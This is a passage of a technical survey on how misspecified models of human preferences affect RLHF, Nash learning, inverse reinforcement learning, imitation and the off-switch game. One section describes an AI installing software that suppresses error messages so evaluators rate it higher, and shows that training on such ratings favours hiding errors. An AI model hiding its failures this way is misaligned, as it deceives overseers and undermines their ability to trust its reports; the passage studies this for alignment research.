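RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons. Gölz and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) with showing that this amounts to the Borda voting rule, which ranks responses by the share of their comparisons that they win. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins must equal its actual share, because otherwise changing that response's score would improve the fit. If all responses face opponents from the same distribution, a higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores and the actual shares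 put the responses in the same order.

Without a KL limit, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount, and at most about β²/4. DPO has the same distortion because the policy class is unrestricted in this setting.

A KL limit can make matters much worse. This example uses the construction in Gölz and colleagues' proof, with β = 10. One person in 5,000 values response b at 1 and responses a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility is about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b. Both nearly always lose to c, but b beats c 2.5 times in 10,000 because of its few enthusiasts, while a beats c only 2.2 times.

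If a and b each make up only one in 100,000 of the responses people see, almost all comparisons involving a or b are against c, and the fitted reward ranks b above a even though 73 percent of people prefer a to b. Without a KL limit this does no harm, because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and practically never gives c, and the KL limit is ln 2, which is just enough to move all the probability to either a or b. RLHF then moves it all to b, and the average utility is about a five-hundredth of what it would have been with a.

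The distortion in this construction grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair don't come independently from one distribution, then for some populations no bound in terms of β holds. However, both results rely on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

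### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback sets up a game between two players instead of fitting a reward. Each player chooses a policy within the KL limit. A player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers their policy's response to the other's, minus the probability that the person prefers the other's. The method returns a policy that is part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. Because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, people prefer this policy's responses to those of any other allowed policy at least half the time.

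Without a KL limit, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery and Wang and colleagues call the von Neumann winner. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the solution is that response. Otherwise, it may have to randomize. In the 70 percent cycle, it gives each response a third of the time, and no policy can beat it on average. Such a policy always exists, even if the preferences fit no reward and no mixture of individual rewards. Wang and colleagues show how to find it in tasks with many steps by solving a two-player game. If preferences depend only on how the task ends, each player can run an existing reinforcement learning algorithm independently.

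To get from win rates to average utility, Gölz and colleagues use straight lines to bound the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope in utility is β/4, and over the whole range from 0 to 1 it rises by σ(β) − ½. For any two policies π and π′ it follows that

(win rate of π against π′) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(π) − (σ(β) − ½) · U(π′),

where U is average utility. Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the allowed policy with the highest average utility. The left side is then at least zero, so the ratio of U(π′) to U(π) is at most β/4 divided by σ(β) − ½. This equals the unavoidable distortion exactly. With β = 4.6, the Nash policy achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility.

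The proof works because the Nash policy competes directly with every allowed policy, including the best one. In the earlier example, RLHF instead ranked a and b by their results against a third response, c. The Nash policy gives a, which 73 percent of people prefer to b. The proof also holds for other limits on the policy, such as one on the chi-squared divergence, as long as any mixture of two allowed policies is allowed.

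| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and β²/4 | At least exponential in β, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

### What the Nash policy gives up

When everyone shares one reward, RLHF with enough data finds the best allowed policy, but the Nash policy may be worse. Suppose β is 10 and everyone has the same utilities. Policy A's response is always worth 0.4, while policy B's is worth 1 in 45 percent of cases and 0 otherwise. Developers can choose A, B or any mixture. B has the higher average utility, 0.45, but people prefer A's response 54 percent of the time. The Nash policy is therefore A, which wins more often but by smaller margins.

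The method also needs data on how people compare rare responses with each other. With the frequencies in the RLHF example, a and b are paired once in five billion comparisons. Such pairs are hard to sample, so the error terms in the finite-sample guarantee grow as the rarest response becomes rarer.

Realizability matters again when win rates have to be learned from a limited sample of prompts and pairs. Gölz and colleagues avoid the issue by analyzing one prompt at a time with unlimited data. In practice, developers would need a model that predicts choices between pairs, and the model class might not contain the true win rates. If the learned win rates are within ζ of the truth for every pair, the resulting policy still wins at least ½ − ζ of the time against any allowed policy. By the inequality above, its guaranteed average utility falls by at most 4ζ/β. With ζ = 0.05 and β = 4.6, that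 is about 0.04, so small errors weaken the guarantee only slightly. But if the errors are small only on average, they can be concentrated on pairs that people rarely compare, and the coverage problem returns.

### Is average utility the right target?

A response can have high average utility and still be much worse for a minority. If 60 percent of people value a response at 1 and the rest value it at 0, its average utility is 0.6, which is higher than that of a response everybody values at 0.55. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population, and they leave fairness to future work.

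Comparing utilities across people also requires a common scale, which the model infers from how consistently people choose. Suppose two people feel equally strongly about A and B but in opposite directions. One picks their favourite 99 percent of the time, while the other answers carelessly and picks theirs only 60 percent. With β = 4.6, the model assigns the first person a utility difference of 1 and the second a difference of 0.09. The first person's wishes count eleven times as much in the average, and the distortion bounds apply to that average.

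## How wrong can the model of the human be before the inferred reward misleads?

The preference model misread the careless person because it assumed that everyone chooses equally consistently. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem on a larger scale, because its model of human behaviour may be wrong about how noisily a person chooses, or about their patience, beliefs or options. Some of these errors are harmless, but others can reverse the inferred reward.

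### Which errors does a behavioural model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function f that turns any reward into a policy. The person really behaves according to another function, g. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*). With unlimited data it settles on a reward R̂ that satisfies

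f(R̂) = g(R*).

The 2023 paper counts two rewards as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace this yes-or-no test with a distance. To compute it, they remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescale both rewards to the same size, and halve the ordinary distance between the results. The distance runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. The regret from optimizing the inferred reward R̂ instead of the true reward R*, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times this distance.

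The model f tolerates g up to ε if every R̂ that fits g(R*) is within ε of R*, whatever R* is. (The full definition also requires f to identify rewards to within ε when it is correct, and g never to produce a policy that f rules out.) If a correct f would reveal the exact ranking of policies, then f tolerates g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some function t that moves each reward by at most ε. In other words, the person can be biased, but only in ways that make them look like an unbiased person with slightly different wants.

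The three standard behavioural models are the optimal rule, the Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people maximize their reward plus a bonus for keeping their present and future actions random. The 2023 paper gives these results for an observer who is right about the person's patience and environment.

| Assumed behaviour | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
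|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action stays possible and the best actions stay the most likely | Wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

A wrong noise level changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which is harmless unless a system weighs that reward against something else, such as a KL penalty or another person's reward. In the Boltzmann model, a factor k multiplies every action's long-term value and sets how consistently the person picks better actions. Suppose k is 2 and someone picks the better of two options 88 percent of the time, so the options differ in value by 1. An observer who assumes that k is 4 infers a difference of 0.5. All other differences are halved too, so the ranking stays correct.

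The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of noise but not bias. A biased person's most likely action is sometimes a bad one, and the inferred reward then ranks that action as the best. The optimality model fails even more easily, because under it, every mistake counts as evidence of what the person wants.

### Wrong assumptions about patience and risk

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later. They take the 1, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them now. An observer who assumes optimal choice and a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that 0.9 times the later reward is less than 1, so the later reward must be below 1.11. If a robot relying on this conclusion can immediately give the person either the 1.5 reward or another worth 1.2, it picks the 1.2 and the person loses 0.3.

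A Boltzmann observer would get an exact figure from how consistently the person chooses, but that figure would be further off. The person's choices reveal a difference in value of 0.25. Solving 1 − 0.9x = 0.25 gives x = 0.83, so the observer infers that the later reward is smaller than the one the person took.

In this example, smaller errors distort the inferred reward less. An observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.51 would infer 1.47, which is nearly right. But Skalse and Abate prove that this doesn't hold for every reward. For all three standard models, and in any environment where actions make a difference, no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards.

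The proof relies on large payments that cancel out. Consider a loan that is worth 90.5 to a person now and costs them 100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total value is 90.5 − 90 = 0.5, so they take it. An observer who knows the cost but assumes a discount factor of 0.89 infers an immediate benefit of 89.5, because 89.5 − 89 is also 0.5. This estimate is only about 1 percent too low, but a robot that combines it with the correct discount factor values the loan at 89.5 − 90 = −0.5 and turns it down.

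A robot that kept using 0.89 in the same environment would copy the person's choice, so the mistake may only show up when something changes. If the payments can be arbitrarily large compared with what is at stake, even a tiny error in the discount factor can reverse the decision, which makes this a collapse. If the payments are limited, the damage shrinks in proportion to the error. The limit may be high in practice, since decisions about education or housing often involve large costs and benefits that nearly cancel. Estimates of how people discount the future also vary widely, so an error of only 0.01 would be optimistic. The problem disappears in special cases, such as when only one transition has a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

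Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about the consequences of actions. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 to a person if it goes well and −50 if they get injured. The risk of injury is 2 percent, but the person thinks it is 1 percent, so the shortcut seems worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. An observer who assumes the person knows the real risk solves 0.98 + 0.02x = 0.49 and infers that an injury is worth −24.5, about half the real harm. A robot using this figure would accept a shortcut with a 3 percent risk, which has a true value of −0.53.

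An error of one percentage point halves the inferred harm because the inference depends on the ratio of the believed risk to the real one. For rarer harms, that ratio can easily be much further from 1. This failure can occur with an ordinary reward function if a person is overconfident about a rare danger.

### When small errors in predicted behaviour matter

Even a very good behavioural model would predict people's actions only approximately. Skalse and Abate prove that, without limits on the possible rewards, no continuous model guarantees a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards, however small the change in the policy. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

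The inferred reward can mislead when people hardly care which option they get. Someone who slightly prefers A to B might choose it 50.1 percent of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.9 percent of the time. Their policies are almost the same even though they rank the options in opposite order. Requiring the reward function to have a certain size doesn't solve this, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of rewards and penalties that cancel out.

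When a person very strongly prefers one option, their choices also reveal little about how they rank the others. If three options are worth 20, 10 and 0, a Boltzmann chooser with k = 1 picks the first 99.995 percent of the time. It picks the first just as often if they are worth 20, 0 and 10, so a small error in the model of the human can swap the second and third options in the inferred ranking. The swap has no effect until the first option is unavailable.

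The Boltzmann model regains a guarantee if the part of the reward that affects behaviour is neither tiny nor huge. A standard compactness argument then shows that, for every ε, the inferred reward stays within ε of the true one if the policy error is small enough, but it doesn't show how small. The nearly indifferent person is also less worrying than the theorem suggests. The distance rescales rewards, so it counts a trivial mistake like a serious one, even though someone who is nearly indifferent loses very little from it.

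Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a condition under which the error shrinks at a known rate. They describe the reward by parameters θ and require strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downwards in θ at a rate of at least c. If θ* is the truth and θ̂ the estimate, then

average squared distance between θ̂ and θ* ≤ (2/c) · KL(person ‖ model),

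where the divergence compares the person's action probabilities with the model's at θ*, averaged over the situations the person visits.

With unlimited data, the proof compares the average log-probability of the person's actions under the model at θ̂ and at θ*. The average is highest at θ̂, and by the curvature condition it is lower at θ* by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. This gap is at most the KL divergence, because no model predicts the person better than the person's own action probabilities do. The argument requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, which developers can check.

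The factor 2/c can be large. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with k = 1, let θ be the difference in value and p the probability of choosing the first. The curvature is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice but 0.01 when p is 99 percent. If θ can be large enough to make p 99 percent, 2/c is about 200, and a KL divergence of 0.001 allows an error of 0.45 in θ. For payments that cancel, changing θ doesn't change behaviour, so c is zero and there is no bound. The condition therefore rules out the rewards that cause the collapse in the loan example.

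The condition can also fail in simple environments. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe a small grid where going up is the best action if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even when the condition holds, a long horizon can make the bound too large to be useful. Their bound on the KL divergence for a wrong discount factor is proportional to the error in that factor, but it is still about 167 with five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98.

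They also prove a worst-case result without log-concavity. For tasks with continuous actions, the model can be arbitrarily close to the person in every situation while the squared error in θ exceeds half its largest possible value. The proof takes a finite set of observed actions and constructs a person with a narrow spike of extra probability around each of them. This construction is implausible because the spikes are so narrow that such a person would almost never take those actions.

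Their experiments showed no such fragility. In gridworlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, ten real people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In both settings, the inferred reward improved as the behavioural model got closer to the demonstrator. But the unknown reward was always a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were never several unknown reward values that could cancel out.

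Ordinary biases can still seriously mislead reward inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners given a simulated person's type of irrationality with learners that always assume Boltzmann choice. In random environments and a driving task, the wrong assumption hurt inference much more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

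### Options the person never considered

A learner with a correct model of how people choose can still infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

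Repeated purchases make the error worse. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that the shopper values the flashy pack one unit more than the cheap one, or one unit less. Under the Boltzmann rule with k = 1, each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of the flashy pack by e, so ten purchases multiply them by about 22,000, even though the purchases are no evidence of which pack the shopper would prefer.

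Freedman and colleagues simulated errors in a robot's list of the options available to a person. In four gridworlds, the robot learned from the person's demonstrated routes how bad it was to cross lava or take extra time. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of error they tested, but the average was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options plus a better one that the person lacked. When the list also left out some of the person's real options, the average rose to 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2.

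In the extreme cases, the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants. For instance, someone who can only take long routes through lava picks the least bad one. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long walks. The paper suggests giving robots a long list of possible options, because a longer list is more likely to include the worse options the person rejected.

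The paper also proves that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not, because every harmful mix-up is then matched by a helpful one. Real oversights are unlikely to be so balanced. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked a better one that avoided the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

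### Can a learner infer people's biases as well?

If a fixed behavioural model is wrong, developers could use a larger class of models and let the learner infer the person's biases along with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails if the class contains every possible bias. Realizability then holds because the class includes the person's true biases and reward, but no amount of behaviour can identify them.

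A planner is a model of how a person's reward leads to their behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. A person who pursues a reward perfectly acts exactly like someone who has the opposite reward and perfectly minimises that reward. Whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

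Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Since any explanation determines the person's behaviour, none can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Several absurd explanations are almost that simple, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they get a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to a program, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Observing the person for longer never changes the odds between these two, because they predict the same behaviour.

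These results require a programming language that can express such operations briefly. The paper also conjectures that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, citing the number and variety of human biases. The main problem remains without this conjecture, since the absurd explanations would be hard to exclude even if the sensible one were equally simple.

Nobody interprets behaviour without assumptions. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share assumptions about what others want and how they plan. Developers could build some of these into a learner, such as the assumption that people rarely want to be injured. People's answers about what they want are useful evidence only under similar assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour and may be biased. The theorem shows that a more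 flexible model of the human needs additional assumptions to compensate, but it doesn't predict that reward learning will fail.

### Feedback that is wrong in particular situations

People who evaluate an AI system's work may see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) considers an AI that installs software and can leave the log empty by suppressing error messages. The paper represents the evaluator by a belief function, which gives the probability the evaluator assigns to each possible course of events after seeing the log.

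In a simplified version, the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 1, a reported failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The log shows only errors, so it is empty after either a success or a hidden failure. If the evaluator sees an empty log and thinks the probability of a hidden failure is p, they rate the outcome 1 − 3p.

| What the AI does | Average true reward | Average rating | Average rating if p = ½ |
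|---|---|---|---|
| Reports errors | 0 | −1.5p | −0.75 |
| Hides errors | −0.5 | 1 − 3p | −0.5 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding errors whenever p is below ⅔. Even an evaluator who knows that half of all installations fail, and therefore sets p to ½, rates the AI that hides errors higher. More ratings won't help, because the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. Any system that influences what its evaluators see could have this incentive.

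*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling what evaluators believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly. In the example, a developer who knows p and the value of a success can work out the value of a hidden failure from the rating of an empty log. If the developer assumes p̂ instead of p, the answer is 1 − 3p/p̂. With p = 0.1 and p̂ = 0.2, a hidden failure seems to be worth −0.5 instead of −2. As with the risky shortcut, the result depends on the ratio of p to p̂, so an error of a given size in p̂ distorts it most when evaluators rarely suspect anything.

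*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased on a fraction α of inputs. It considers two possible worlds that differ only in which answers are better on those inputs, where the labels lean one way or the other by ε. According to the abstract, a learner needs exponentially many samples to tell the worlds apart unless it knows which inputs are affected.

The theorem doesn't support this claim. If S is the reward at stake, it shows that in one of the worlds the regret after n queries is at least

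(S/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ is about 8ε² for small ε.

This lower bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, so it rules out success only when n is below the order of 1/(αε²). With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it implies that reducing the regret to 1 percent of S takes at least 4,000 queries. If the learner knows which inputs are affected, the paper's method looks through about 23,000 inputs on average but needs labels for only about 230. That knowledge saves labels, but the theorem doesn't show that the saving is exponential.

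A more basic problem with the setup is that, with two possible answers, no number of labels can distinguish the two worlds as defined. The labels favour the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other, but the better answer is also different in the two worlds, so the labels have the same distribution in both. Knowing which inputs are affected isn't enough unless developers also know that the labels there are reversed or can get better ones.

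How much an error in the model of the human matters depends on how often the affected inputs come up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, errors on a fraction α of inputs reduce the average reward by at most α, so errors on 1 percent of inputs reduce it by at most 0.01. But if those same inputs make up half of what the system encounters after deployment, the loss can reach 0.5.

Better labels on the affected inputs can fix the problem. If one yes-or-no question determines the right answers on all of them, and careful evaluators are independently right 60 percent of the time, about 230 of their labels are enough to answer it with 99 percent confidence. Each separate question needs its own labels. Gaikwad suggests finding the affected inputs by looking where two preference models disagree or where a model fits a held-out audit set poorly. But two models trained on the same biased labels may well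 agree, so the audit set needs labels from people who don't share the bias. The paper describes simulations to test this approach but reports no results.

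## Can a learner compete with the best policy it has, assuming nothing more?

The methods so far build a model of what people want, such as a reward function or a set of win rates, and then act on it. Agnostic policy learning uses no such model. The learner has a policy class, takes actions, observes the rewards it earns, and must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best in the class. The guarantee doesn't assume that any class contains the true reward, the true value of each action, or a correct description of the environment.

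The loss therefore has no term that grows with ζ, but the amount of data needed can be enormous. The learner can meet the guarantee by testing every policy about 1/ε² times, or by acting at random and judging each policy by the attempts that matched its choices. With two actions and 50 steps, a random attempt matches a given policy about once in 10^15 tries. Li explains that for some policy classes, no method does much better than these brute-force methods.

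### How large is a policy class?

In classification, the VC dimension determines how much data an agnostic learner needs. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) introduces a counterpart for reinforcement learning, the spanning capacity. This is the largest number of state-action pairs that are each reached by at least one policy in the class at a single step, over all steps and all deterministic environments. It therefore depends only on the policy class.

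Suppose a task has 50 steps, two actions and 1,000 possible situations at each step. Each of the 50,000 policies in a class takes the default action in every situation but one. Without randomness, every policy follows the same path until it reaches its exception. Policies can leave that path at only 50 places, so the spanning capacity is 51.

With a simulator, a learner can use this by building trees. It simulates one outcome for each action that some policy in the class would take at the start, then does the same from each resulting situation until the task ends. One finished tree shows what every policy would have earned, just as one labelled example tests every classifier. In the example, about 2,900 trees are enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best with 95 percent probability. Building them takes at most 7.4 million simulated steps, while testing the policies one by one would take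 about 7 billion.

Li proves that the number of samples a learner needs with a simulator must grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity, because an environment's only reward may lie at any one of the reachable combinations. This is a serious limit for flexible classes, since even for linear policies with two features, the spanning capacity grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a language model, it is at least the number of different responses to a prompt that some setting of the weights would produce. The learner may have to try these responses one by one, as in the earlier search for one good response in a million.

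### Why it matters where the learner can start

Building a tree requires going back to a situation and trying a different action. Developers can do this with text by restoring the first half of a response, but they can't return a real user to their state of mind before a reply. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, and Li's thesis work out how much depends on this kind of access.

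| What the learner can do | Data needed to match the best policy in the class |
|---|---|
| Return to any earlier situation | Roughly proportional to the spanning capacity |
| Only start from the beginning | Sometimes more than any polynomial in the spanning capacity |
| Also start from a varied set of situations | Exponential in the number of steps for some problems, even if the set has good coverage |
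| Start from varied situations and return to earlier ones | Polynomial, if a few underlying states explain everything and coverage is good |

The hard cases resemble combination locks. The learner earns a reward only after a long run of correct actions, and one mistake leads to a dead end. Each underlying state has so many possible appearances that the learner almost never sees the same one twice, so it can't tell when it went wrong. Li proves that the learner can need exponentially many samples even with a full simulator, only two underlying states per step, and a policy class that contains the optimal policy. Realizability helps here because a learner with a modest class of value functions that contains the true one can exploit the simplicity of these environments.

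If the learner can only start from the beginning, there may also be so many different locks that it never sees the same one twice. Li has a positive result for classes, like the 50,000 policies above, in which each policy behaves like one of a few core policies in all but a few situations.

Varied starting points can be useless on their own. In one construction, a quarter of them lie on the path to the reward, and another quarter lie on a decoy path where the final action has the opposite effect. The other half lead to a coin flip. Any fixed sequence of actions, including the right one, earns ½ on average from these starting points. But a learner that can return to the same final situation and try both actions several times will discover which path it is on. The algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues uses this idea, working backwards from the last step to build a small table that predicts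 the value of every policy in the class.

### Copying an expert

Imitation learning needs no observed reward, because the learner tries to copy the behaviour in recordings of an expert. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the recordings to infer a reward, with the risks described in the previous section, but behaviour cloning only predicts the expert's next action. Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is a form of behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning usually minimizes log loss, which is equivalent to maximizing likelihood.

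An old worry about behaviour cloning is that errors accumulate. A policy that goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and can't recover will fail in 63 percent of tasks with 1,000 steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that log loss avoids this growth if the policy class contains the expert. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy falls short of the expert by at most

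√( 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of recordings and |Π| the number of policies. For a million policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.06, whether a sequence has ten tokens or 1,000. A longer sequence offers more chances to go wrong, but it also contains more evidence against a wrong policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

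### What happens over 1,000 tokens

The picture changes when the expert is outside the class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure misspecification by the squared Hellinger distance D², the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible sequences, where P and Q are the probabilities that two policies give a sequence. They look for guarantees of the form

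D²(learned policy, expert) ≤ M · (smallest D² between the class and the expert) + sampling error.

The shortfall in reward is at most D, so a factor of M in this bound multiplies the possible shortfall by √M. For log loss, M is roughly H·log W, where H is the sequence length and W is the largest ratio of the probability the expert gives a token to the probability a policy in the class gives it.

Suppose an expert writes 1,000-token responses, choosing each token from two words. It picks each of the two with equal probability, except on one prompt in 1,000, where it always writes one fixed response. The class contains two models. Model A matches the expert exactly on ordinary prompts but gives each token of the fixed response a probability of only 1 percent. Model B gets the fixed response exactly right but picks the first word 54 percent of the time on ordinary prompts.

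Model A's log loss exceeds the expert's by about 4,600 nats on the fixed response, or 4.6 nats per response on average. Model B's excess is 0.0032 nats per ordinary token, or 3.2 nats per response. With enough data, minimizing log loss therefore selects model B.

A mismatch of four percentage points per token becomes obvious over a long response. The expert uses the first word at most 520 times in about 90 percent of ordinary responses, while model B does so in 11 percent. If the reward is 1 for staying within that limit and 0 otherwise, model B's average reward is 0.79 lower than the expert's. For any reward between 0 and 1, model A's average is at most 0.001 below the expert's. With ten-token responses, log loss would still pick model B, but model B's average reward would be at most about 0.10 below the expert's.

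This is amplification, and it becomes a collapse if W is unbounded. If model A gave the fixed response a probability of zero, a learner minimizing log loss would reject model A after seeing that response once, however rare it was. Measuring misspecification by chi-squared divergence removes the factor M from the bound for log loss. But by that measure model A is about 10^1997 away from the expert, so the bound is useless.

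### Better guarantees cost computation

The recordings contain enough information to avoid this amplification. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a statistical method, the ρ-estimator, keeps M constant however long the sequences are. It compares each policy with every rival on whole sequences and replaces the logarithm of their probability ratio with a function that stays between −1 and 1. In the example, the fixed response can count at most 1 against model A, and it comes up once in 1,000 prompts. An ordinary response counts about 0.55 in model A's favour on average, so the ρ-estimator picks model A.

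Comparing all pairs of policies in this way is impractical for a large model. Developers who are training a small model to copy a larger one can see the larger model's probabilities. Mixing a little of these into the small model's probabilities during training removes the dependence on W but not the factor H.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits each position's predictor in turn, without looking ahead, must have a factor of order H on some problem, even with unlimited data. The class in their proof has separate parameters for each position, and its smallest D² is 2^(−H). For 1,000 tokens that is about 10^(−301), so the theorem implies only a negligible loss. The example above is better evidence that the problem matters for log loss, because its misspecification is of a realistic size.

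There are also limits on what other fast algorithms can achieve. Rohatgi and colleagues consider simple models whose token probabilities depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can keep M constant for all such models, assuming that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof doesn't rule out a factor such as √H.

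For these models with a vocabulary of two tokens, the paper gives an algorithm that uses more computation to improve accuracy. It splits each sequence into chunks of K tokens and applies a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator to each chunk, which reduces M to about H/K. With 1,000 tokens, chunks of ten would reduce M from about 1,000 to 100. But the bound on the running time would then be roughly e^100, even ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so the algorithm is not yet a practical way to train a model.

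### Does it help to ask the expert?

Recordings show only the situations the expert got into. In interactive imitation, the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations that result, so the learner can practise recovering from its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, interactive imitation need not beat training with log loss on recordings alone unless the class has additional structure.

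Even very detailed advice may not help if the expert's policy is outside the class. Li studies an expert who reports how much reward would follow from any action if the expert took over afterwards. The amount of data the learner needs doesn't depend on the spanning capacity if the class contains the expert's policy, but otherwise the learner may need at least as many queries as the spanning capacity.

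In Li's example, the expert succeeds from almost anywhere because it has the right final answer for each of a huge number of end situations. No policy in the class has these answers, but one policy succeeds through a hidden shortcut. The expert rates every early action as perfect because it can still succeed afterward, so its ratings don't help the learner find the shortcut, and the learner has to check the policies one by one.

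Other work also allows the expert to fall outside the policy class but adds another assumption. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) treats imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward function under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The opponent's reward class must contain the true reward, so the approach assumes realizability for the reward instead of the expert's policy.

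*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitators in an environment that may behave differently from the one in the recordings, and its guarantee weakens gradually as misspecification grows. But its misspecification level, ζ, is the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once during a task, in whichever environment this is more likely. A policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing at each step has a ζ of about 0.63 over 1,000 steps, so the length of the task affects ζ instead of the factor multiplying it.

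### Who sets the standard?

Imitation has an advantage over methods that learn a reward, because a close imitator does nearly as well as the expert by the person's true objective, even if nobody can write that objective down. Across all reward functions whose total lies between 0 and 1, the imitator's largest possible shortfall equals the total variation distance between its behaviour and the expert's. That distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all sequences.

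But the guarantee is only relative to the expert, who can be anyone. If the shopper never notices the cheaper peanuts, a perfect imitator also buys the expensive ones and has zero regret relative to the shopper.

Agnostic policy learning can do better than any demonstrator, but it treats the observed reward as the true reward. In the earlier example of the AI that installs software, even an evaluator who knew how often installations fail rated hiding errors higher than reporting them. With enough data, an agnostic learner with both policies in its class returns the one that hides errors. This meets the learner's guarantee, but the returned policy's true reward is 0.5 lower than that of the policy that reports errors.

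## Does an assistant still defer when its prior excludes the true objective?

In an assistance game, the robot treats the reward as unknown and the human's behaviour as evidence about it, whereas an agnostic learner takes the reward it observes as the true one. A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them correct its mistakes. But that reason depends on the robot's prior, so it can disappear when the prior is wrong.

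### The off-switch game

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines a solution to an assistance game as a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, with the highest expected total reward when the human's goal is drawn from the prior. A solution is therefore only optimal on average over the goals in the prior.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a very small game of this kind. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it or presses the off switch. A rational human allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring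 is worth

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),
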